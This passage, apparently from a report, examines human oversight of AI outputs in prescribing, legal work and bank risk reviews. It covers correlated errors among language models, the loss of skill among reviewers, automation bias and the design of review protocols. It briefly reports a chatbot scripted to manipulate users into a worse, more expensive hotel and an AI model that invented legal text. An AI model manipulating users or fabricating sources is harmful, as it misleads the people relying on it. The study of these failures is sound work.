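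Utah's newer pilots partly address this. According to FOX 13, a third company, August AI, will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones, and outside evaluators will assess the system. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that prescribers will at first review August AI's refills before they are issued, and later switch to reviewing them afterwards. A later review can't stop the first bad prescription, but it may reveal a pattern in time to protect other patients.

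Evidence from an early phase also becomes unreliable when the product changes. In a commentary that TechTarget cites, the health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it received at the start. A state could require new advance review after each major update, just as the bank would resume full checks if a spot check found that its tool had gotten worse.

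Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, raise a longer-term objection to removing people. They argue that AI performs reliably only on common cases, so automating those leaves clinicians with the hardest ones while their expertise declines from lack of practice. They offer no new data for this. If they are right, clinicians have a reason to keep handling some common cases themselves, which they could do without approving every AI output.

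Dropping the human check would also change what a signature means. Nolla's prescriptions will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them and, after the first 100 patients, nobody reads them before they go out. A pharmacist who sees the name will reasonably assume that a clinician made the decision. If a regulator concludes that a machine can safely prescribe acne cream without human review, the prescription should state that a machine prescribed it.

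## Choosing reviewers and keeping them able to check

A firm that decides to check an output must also choose a reviewer. The reviewer can be the professional who used the tool, a second professional, a specialist team or another AI system. These reviewers differ in cost and in independence, meaning how likely they are to avoid repeating a mistake made by a person or a model.

The professional who used the tool is usually the quickest reviewer because she already knows the file. She can compare a quotation with its source as well as anyone. But she has read the AI's answer, probably wrote the prompt, and wants to finish, so she would have trouble noticing if she had asked the wrong question.

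A second professional has none of this history unless a colleague passes it on. A specialist team feels even less pressure from the author's deadline, and its members see enough outputs to learn how a tool tends to fail. Solicitors Journal's *Inside the growing judgement gap*, an opinion piece, recommends "verification roles" for subject experts but doesn't test the idea. A likely weakness is that the team knows only what is in the file. Authors may also take less care if they know a team will review their work.

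| Reviewer | Independence | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who used the tool | Low | Her own time, with no need to learn the file | Keeps the assumptions behind her prompt |
| Second professional | High if she works from the sources, low if she starts from a colleague's answer | Roughly doubles the review time | Repeats her colleague's review |
| Specialist team | High | Salaries, training and time to learn each file | Lacks facts that aren't in the file |
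| Another AI model | Lower than it appears | Little per output, plus human time spent on its warnings | Makes the same mistake as the original model |

### When a second person helps

For decades, children's hospitals have had a second nurse check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of one such hospital. The observers recorded whether the second nurse worked independently or was "primed", meaning her colleague had shared information that could influence her. For example, a nurse who works out the dose from the prescription herself is checking independently, while one who hears "that's 2.5 ml, isn't it?" is primed.

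The nurses nearly always did the double checks the hospital required, but rarely did them independently. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with one nurse checking alone. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

According to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the same research, errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules didn't require. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a specific doubt, so her colleague knows where to look. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations. Either way, a firm should make it easy for staff to request a second reader.

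The wider evidence is thin. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies of varying quality, only three of them randomised. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports the review's conclusion that there is too little evidence to link double-checking with lower error rates than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies hadn't established whether the second check was independent, so the review provides little evidence on whether independent checks work.

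The intensive care article also attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. This is plausible because a drug chart lists every dose due, so a second nurse can see if one has been missed.

A second check is worth much more if it is independent of the first. With the bank's original tool, 20 wrong reports a month get past a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. A second reviewer who independently catches 60% of those leaves eight. At £20,000 per missed error, she prevents £240,000 of losses and costs £200,000. If she copies the first review, the bank still spends the £200,000 but all 20 errors get through. Real reviewers will fall between these two cases, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for another.

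People can easily lose an independent view. In *Cork v Smith*, the senior associate abandoned the correct result of her own search once she saw her junior's answer. A second reviewer should therefore receive the question and the sources without a colleague's conclusion.

### Asking another model

Language models often make the same mistakes, which limits how well a second AI model can review the first one's work. If its mistakes were different, it would be an excellent reviewer, because it is cheap, doesn't get tired and has no deadline.

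*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on standard test questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Choosing a different vendor doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

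*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. In the most extreme case, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six other questions 36 of them did. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most common one. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also make the models appear to share a wrong answer.

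The most relevant test for lawyers is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

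Several models may be more useful for finding the questions a person should check. For 98.4% of the questions in the same test, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. If a firm sent a person every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the questions could go unchecked with a wrong answer. But the person might have to check a large share of the questions, and would still have to work out which model was right.

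A second model can catch far fewer errors when it is wrong on the same reports as the first. Suppose a second model answers the same questions as the bank's tool, and a person investigates whenever they disagree. The tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 reports. If the second model is wrong on 5% of reports and its errors are independent of the tool's, it will be wrong on only two or three of those 50, so at least 47 will produce a disagreement. If it is wrong on 30 of the 50 and gives the same wrong answer as the tool on 87% of those, 26 errors will pass unnoticed and the catch rate will be 48%. The overlap of 30 is invented, and the 87% comes from multiple-choice questions, where models have few wrong answers to choose from. A bank would have to measure both figures on its own reports.

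AI can still be a good second reader alongside a person. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). This is strong evidence that software can take over part of a second human reader's work on a narrow task, but it doesn't show that one language model can check another's legal argument.

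### Looking something up and asking for an opinion

Unlike a second model, a citation checker compares a case's name and reference with a database of real judgments. It can fail because the database is incomplete or the reference is in an unusual format, but neither problem has much to do with why the original model invented the case. The checker's errors are therefore nearly independent of the model's. However, it checks only whether the case exists.

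A second model can try to answer a broader question, such as whether the case supports the argument, but its answer is an opinion and may repeat the original model's misunderstanding. Some products combine a database search with a model's reading of the results and might display a single green tick for both. A buyer should ask the vendor what the database search alone confirms, because a reviewer can safely rely on the search for much less than the tick implies.

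A model checks text better when it is given the source. In *Cork v Smith*, the AI program identified the invented text as false only after the associate pasted in the real rule. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability must come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, since consensus between models doesn't provide it.

A sensible division of work is to have software look up everything a database can settle, have a second model check the output against the actual sources, and reserve people's time for judgement. The second model's warnings are best treated as leads to investigate.

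### Thirteen reviewers or 27 minutes

Human review fails when there aren't enough reviewers, however independent they are. Suppose a full check of one of the bank's reports takes two hours. Checking 1,000 reports a month then takes 2,000 hours. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the bank needs about 13 reviewers who do nothing else. An independent second check on every report would raise that to about 27.

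Now suppose the bank employs three reviewers. They have 450 hours between them, or 27 minutes per report, which is less than a quarter of the time the job takes. If the bank's policy still says that a person reviews every report, the manager has in effect decided on a 27-minute review, and she may share the blame for errors the reviewers miss.

She could instead use the 450 hours to check 225 reports properly. If 5% of reports are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, those 225 contain about 11 errors, and reviewers who catch 60% will find about seven. Reviewers who spent 27 minutes on each of the 1,000 reports would find more than that if they caught at least 14% of the 50 errors. Thoroughly checking a random quarter of the reports is therefore a poor way to stop errors.

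The comparison changes if the bank can tell which reports are riskiest. Suppose the 225 riskiest reports contain 30 of the 50 errors. Full checks on those reports would catch 18 errors, so the quick look at everything would have to catch 36% of all errors to match.

Hiring more reviewers may still be worthwhile. At £200 per two-hour check, checking every report costs £155,000 a month more than paying three reviewers. But it catches 12 more errors than checking only the riskiest reports, and catching those errors saves £240,000. A bank that can't recruit ten more reviewers could produce fewer reports with the tool.

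### The ironies of automation

A bank with enough reviewers still has to keep them good at the job. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants.

Designers automate a task partly because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore handles the hardest moments of the job without the routine practice that used to prepare her for them. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though they seem to have less to do.

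Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A reviewer who reads nearly perfect AI reports all day has a similar job, though she can control the pace and look things up.

The argument applies especially to specialist checking teams, whose members start as experts because they have spent years doing the work. If they then only check, they stop practising the skill the firm chose them for. Rotating them between checking and ordinary casework would probably help, although it makes the team more expensive.

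Not every lost skill matters. Few accountants can still do long division quickly, and their audits are no worse for it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this point about "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can pay more attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, degraded or misleading. That exception covers much of a reviewer's job, because she has to notice when the tool is misleading.

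### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from four clinics in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

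The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

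Finding a growth that no software has highlighted is much like catching an error of omission, so the result matters to anyone who relies on people to catch what an AI missed. But the study has serious weaknesses. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

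Other figures make the decline look less alarming. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In their published reply to letters, Budzyń and two of his colleagues describe the work as hypothesis-generating.

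A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
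| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly from the period before AI use to the period after it. Some loss of skill is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last period, and the experience they gained throughout could hide a loss.

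The two studies may both be right because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. This would reassure a hospital that worries about a power cut months later, but less so a firm whose reviewers use AI every day, since they are closer to the Polish doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the software arrived, though ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss.

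Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or a design open to other explanations. That seems fair. A firm has reason to measure whether its reviewers are getting worse, but it has no good estimate of how fast that might happen.

### Juniors who never did the work unaided

Junior reviewers may never acquire the skills that experienced reviewers can lose. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run plants by hand before automation. Later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

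The same may be true of law firms now. A junior who has approved 200 AI summaries of leases may know what a good summary looks like but not the odd places where a break clause can appear, which she would have learned by summarising the leases herself. Solicitors Journal claims that many firms are adopting AI while cutting the senior associates and paralegals who used to review research, but it gives no figures for the cuts.

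If the bank stops hiring trainee reviewers because the AI tool now does their work, it saves money immediately but doesn't run short of reviewers until years later. Suppose two of its 13 reviewers leave each year, and a replacement needs three years of casework to become competent. The bank must then have six trainees at any time. If it stops hiring them, the existing trainees will fill the vacancies for another three years, after which no replacements will be ready.

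Using AI during training doesn't necessarily prevent learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures. In their first 1,000 examinations afterwards, all without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The study included only six doctors and didn't randomly assign them, so the gap could easily reflect differences between the doctors themselves.

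A trainee using colonoscopy software still steers the instrument and looks at the whole image, while the software draws a box around anything suspicious. A junior lawyer who receives a finished memo from an AI has done none of the equivalent work. Trainees' learning may therefore depend less on whether they use AI than on whether they still perform the task themselves.

### What might keep reviewers able to check

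Two letters propose regular periods without the tool as a remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off" practice in routine work or simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-off sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports a trial. The Polish study provides some incidental evidence, because the AI was off for 47% of the colonoscopies after its introduction. If the decline was real, doing nearly half of the colonoscopies without AI didn't prevent it. Longer breaks might work better, or people may need feedback on what they missed, but these are guesses.

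Having reviewers work without the tool also costs money. If the bank's reviewers spend a tenth of their hours preparing reports from scratch, each has 135 hours left for checking, and the bank needs about 15 reviewers instead of 13. In medicine, switching off a helpful tool could harm the patient. A bank or law firm can avoid this problem by having someone do the task unaided, then running the tool on the same file before anything goes to the client.

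Another proposal is to test people periodically without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators. Sánchez makes a similar proposal but says such audits still need validation. Testing can show who needs practice, but it doesn't restore a skill.

Ordinary work is a poor way to test individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after. A firm should pool results across a team or give each person a set of prepared cases that contains more problems than their normal work.

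Supervised drafting is probably the most promising remedy for juniors. The junior writes her own version before seeing the AI's, then goes through the differences with a senior colleague. Solicitors Journal recommends something similar, pairing less experienced staff with experts who can show them how to question an output, but again without testing it. The study by Orzeszko and colleagues comes closest to a test, but it compared supervised training with and without AI, so it can't show what supervision adds.

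Supervised drafting is also useful regardless of how much it teaches. When a junior at the bank repeats the news search before seeing the AI's results, she is doing the re-performance that the bank has to pay for anyway if it wants to measure the tool's omissions.

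## Designing the checking step

Having a junior draft her own version before she sees the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a screen or procedure that makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

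Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report the best-known test of the idea with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people in the United States photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

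| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other.

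Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. People did much better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) also criticize forcing for reducing reliance on correct suggestions.

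The gain and the loss cancelled out because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. If both effects stayed the same with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four percentage points. A bank might accept the lower accuracy if missing a money launderer does far more harm than questioning an honest customer, but it shouldn't assume that a step that makes reviewers more sceptical also makes them more accurate.

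### Recording a view before seeing the AI's

The first design choice is whether reviewers should record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in animal X-rays. One group saw the AI's results along with each X-ray, while the other recorded its own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start accepted the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment before seeing them. On findings where experts seldom disagree, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. These differences are small, and the experiment had too few participants to measure them precisely.

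The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists who judged first probably rejected a lot of good advice.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

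Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their final answers got worse as the AI did. In the last block, their final answers were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. They had often abandoned a correct first answer. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

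Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Physicians' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. However, an AI that is wrong ten times in a row is an extreme case, and the last block also paired each sound with the wrong picture.

Recording a view first gives the reviewer something to compare with the AI's answer, but she still has to decide which one to believe. A sensible but untested rule would let her change her rating only because of a fact she can point to in the file. The form can also make her original answer the default. In the experiment described in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people's first choice is already filled in when the advice arrives, so they must act to change it.

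There is also a case for showing the AI's answer first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A firm that only wants the most accurate answer may do better to show the AI's answer first if the AI is much better than the reviewer. But if the firm relies on the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes, her judgement needs to be independent.

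### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

The next choice is what to show the reviewer beside the output. An explanation may not help her catch errors, because an AI system that gives a wrong answer will usually generate an explanation that fits it. If she looks only for gaps in the logic, she may find none. The explanation exposes the error only if it contains something she can recognise as false, and otherwise it gives her another reason to accept the answer.

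Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendation more often, whether or not it was correct. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites a finding that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate the models are.

The format of the explanation matters too. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a scan and a short description. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

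| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% | +12.2 points |

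The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, and the 30% figure comes from only four cases. GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format. The format's advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted statistically for this, but not when they included only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

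Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors shown a ranked list of five diagnoses stop considering others because the list looks complete. A risk report that lists five factors could similarly keep a compliance officer from thinking of a sixth.

### Links to the source

A link to the original document can help a reviewer catch a wrong answer when an explanation often can't, because the document doesn't come from the AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested both with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanation.

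Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit, and so don't defer to it automatically. They ran five experiments with 731 people, and most of the experiments involved solving a maze with an AI's help. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made checking easy compared with solving the maze themselves. They had little reason to use an explanation that was as hard to follow as the maze.

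Suppose a report on a bank customer contains 20 statements drawn from a 300-page file. If finding each passage takes ten minutes, checking all the statements takes more than three hours, and a reviewer with two hours will skip some. If each statement links to the right page with the passage highlighted, checking them all might take 20 minutes. A link to the front page of the file would save almost no time.

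Links help only when a page can settle the question. They don't help with a judgement, such as whether a customer's business makes sense, or with a fact the report left out. Kim and colleagues add that junk sources and broken links presumably won't help. Links might also reassure a reviewer who never opens them.

### Flags and confidence scores

A screen can also show facts without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended an action, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but when the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

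This suggests that a bank should show its reviewers "three cash deposits of £9,900 in one week" before showing them "high risk". Withholding the recommendation may also help reviewers learn. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people learned more about a subject from an explanation alone than from one with a recommendation. Neither result shows that flags help people notice what the AI missed.

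There is less evidence that confidence scores help. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs, people saw a message with the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was uncertain. They did no better with this message than with the explanation alone.

A confidence score is useful only if outputs with low scores are wrong more often. Suppose a bank's tool gets 50 of 1,000 reports wrong and marks 100 reports as uncertain. If 30 of the wrong reports are among those 100, a marked report is wrong 30% of the time and an unmarked one about 2% of the time, so reviewers should spend longer on the marked ones. If only five are among them, both groups are wrong 5% of the time and the mark is useless. Even in the first case, 20 errors remain in the 900 unmarked reports, which reviewers may now read less carefully.

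### Questions, warnings and accountability

Many forms make reviewers answer a question before they can approve an output. Ghosh and colleagues tested two kinds of question with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got neither question.

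People who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who were asked what would happen if a step failed. But neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no questions, so the paper's claim that the assumptions question reduced overreliance is too strong. A second statistical analysis in the paper associates that question with less accurate feedback than no question. This contradicts the raw results, so one of the two may contain a reporting error.

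Other recent experiments are also discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example into choosing a worse and more expensive hotel. Without a warning, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

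In a 2025 experiment, de Jong and colleagues showed people only part of an AI's explanation, so that people had to work out the rest. Accounts of the experiment conflict. Ghosh and colleagues cite partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance, while *AI Watchdog* cites them as less effective than full ones.

These results suggest that a form should make the reviewer act on the evidence, such as by opening a document, rather than reflect on the AI's answer. Someone can write a thoughtful paragraph about an AI's assumptions without finding out whether its claims are true.

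How well reviewers check also depends on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable for a narrower target, such as response time, or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. This fits the later finding that pay and immediate feedback made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers.

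A manager can unintentionally hold reviewers accountable for speed by ranking them on reports finished per day, even if the bank tells them that accuracy comes first. The manager could instead select a few finished reports each month and have the reviewer explain them in person. Professionals who have been through dozens of these meetings may respond to them less strongly than students in a simulator.

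### What to write before release

Most approval forms require reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. This makes agreeing quicker, which will tempt a tired reviewer with ten reports left. Requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement removes this difference in effort.

The reasons also need to include something another person can test. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should state the condition under which it would have gone the other way. "Low risk, consistent with the customer's profile" would fit thousands of customers, whereas "Low risk because the £60,000 came from the sale of her flat, and medium if it hadn't" can be checked against the record of the sale. A reviewer can still invent a condition, but another person may be able to show that it is false, which they can't do with a vague reason.

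Lumbroso also suggests testing a record by asking whether a second reader could use it to predict what the decision would have been if a fact had been different. He suggests that completed work should also list what nobody verified. This is useful when time runs out, because the next reader will know, for example, that nobody read the last 40 pages.

### A protocol for an AI-drafted customer-risk report

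The bank from the earlier examples could combine these choices. Suppose its AI tool now also rates each customer as low, medium or high risk, and has rated Larch Trading, an invented furniture importer, as low risk. The software shows the draft to the reviewer in stages.

**1. The reviewer gives a provisional rating from the file.** She reads the ownership records and bank statements without seeing the draft, then records a rating and the main facts behind it. She rates Larch medium because it received £180,000 from a company with no obvious connection to furniture. This step is meant to catch a wrong rating in the draft that she would otherwise have adopted. After she saves her answer, the software shows her the draft's statements about ownership and payments, but not its news results or rating.

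**2. Trace each decisive fact to its source.** A decisive fact is one that would change the rating if it were false. The draft describes the £180,000 as a loan under an agreement signed in March, before the money arrived. She opens the agreement and finds that the parties signed it in May, after the money arrived. This step catches errors of commission.

**3. Search for missing evidence.** This step catches errors of omission. She goes through a list of what the file should contain, such as every owner, a full year of statements and the source of the company's funds. Before looking at the AI's search results, she searches the news for each owner, including former names. She finds that a woman who owns 30% of Larch has a fraud conviction under her previous surname, which the AI's search had missed.

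**4. Compare the ratings.** The software now shows the AI's rating and its reasons. She writes down which facts explain the difference and changes her view only because of a fact she has checked. According to the draft, the company that paid the £180,000 used to sell timber under another name. She confirms this in the company register and drops her concern about the connection. This step is meant to catch the AI's faulty reasoning, but it can also catch her own mistakes. If the two ratings had matched, she would still have checked whether they rested on the same facts.

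**5. She gives her reasons, whether or not she agrees.** She writes: "High. A 30% owner has a fraud conviction, and the date of birth in the court report matches her passport. The loan agreement is later than the payment. Without the conviction, medium." This step is meant to catch a conclusion that nobody has reasoned through, because she would struggle to say what would change it.

The order matters most in the third step. If she saw "no adverse news found" before searching, she might search less thoroughly, as the breast-screening readers did.

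### How the steps become rituals

The experiments on forcing lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how people carry out a check after a year of doing it. The hospital double checks are not an encouraging precedent, because the nurses rarely did them independently. Each step in the protocol leaves a record, which a busy reviewer can usually produce faster than she can complete the step itself.

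| Step | How it becomes a ritual | A design that makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional rating | She fills it in after reading the draft, or enters "medium" every time | The software withholds the draft until she saves a rating with facts from the file |
| Tracing facts | She ticks the box without opening the source | She records a detail from the source that isn't in the draft, such as who signed the loan agreement |
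| Missing evidence | She writes "none found" after one quick search | She records the names she searched and the results she ruled out |
| Comparing ratings | She changes her rating to match the AI's | She has to link any change to a document |
| Written reasons | She pastes them from the draft | She states what would have changed the rating, and sometimes explains it in person |

Filling in the provisional rating after seeing the AI's answer is the most misleading of these workarounds, because it makes the AI's opinion look like two independent ones. A copy of the draft in an email or another window lets staff get around the software, so the bank has to control who receives it. Entering "medium" every time is harder to prevent, since it is never far from the right answer and may be an honest opinion.

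Reviewers can also use AI to fill in the form, as the associate in *Cork v Smith* used it to write the firm's explanation. A bank's reviewer could upload the loan agreement to a chatbot and ask who signed it. The chatbot would at least have the real document, but the reviewer still wouldn't have seen the date.

Adding more fields to the review form won't prevent pasted reasons for long. Each new field leaves less time to examine the evidence, and people learn the quickest acceptable way to fill it in. If reviewers paste their reasons because they have 20 minutes for two hours of work, the bank should give them more time before it changes the form.

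### What the steps cost and what they catch

Suppose the protocol takes two hours and costs £200, the same as the bank's full check. The time is split into 30 minutes for the provisional rating, 35 for tracing facts, 30 for missing evidence, ten for comparing ratings and 15 for the reasons. An error that gets through still costs £20,000.

Tracing costs about £58 a report. The bank estimated earlier that one report in 30 describes a payment wrongly. If tracing catches 60% of these, it saves £400 a report. The search for missing evidence costs £50 a report. One report in 70 omits a fraud conviction, so catching 60% of those saves about £171 a report. Both steps are worth doing even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

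The other three steps cost about £92 together and are harder to justify. When 5% of reports are wrong, each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth £10 a report. The provisional rating costs £50, so it has to add at least five points to break even. Cognitive forcing added 19 points to the share of right answers in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Judging first added about four points among the veterinary radiologists and nothing overall among the physicians listening to heart sounds. The bank would therefore have to test the step on its own reports to find out whether it pays for itself.

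With the better tool, which is wrong 1% of the time, each point is worth £2, and the provisional rating would have to add 25 points. None of these experiments found an effect that large. The bank could keep the step for a random sample of reports, which would also give reviewers practice and show how often they disagree with the tool.

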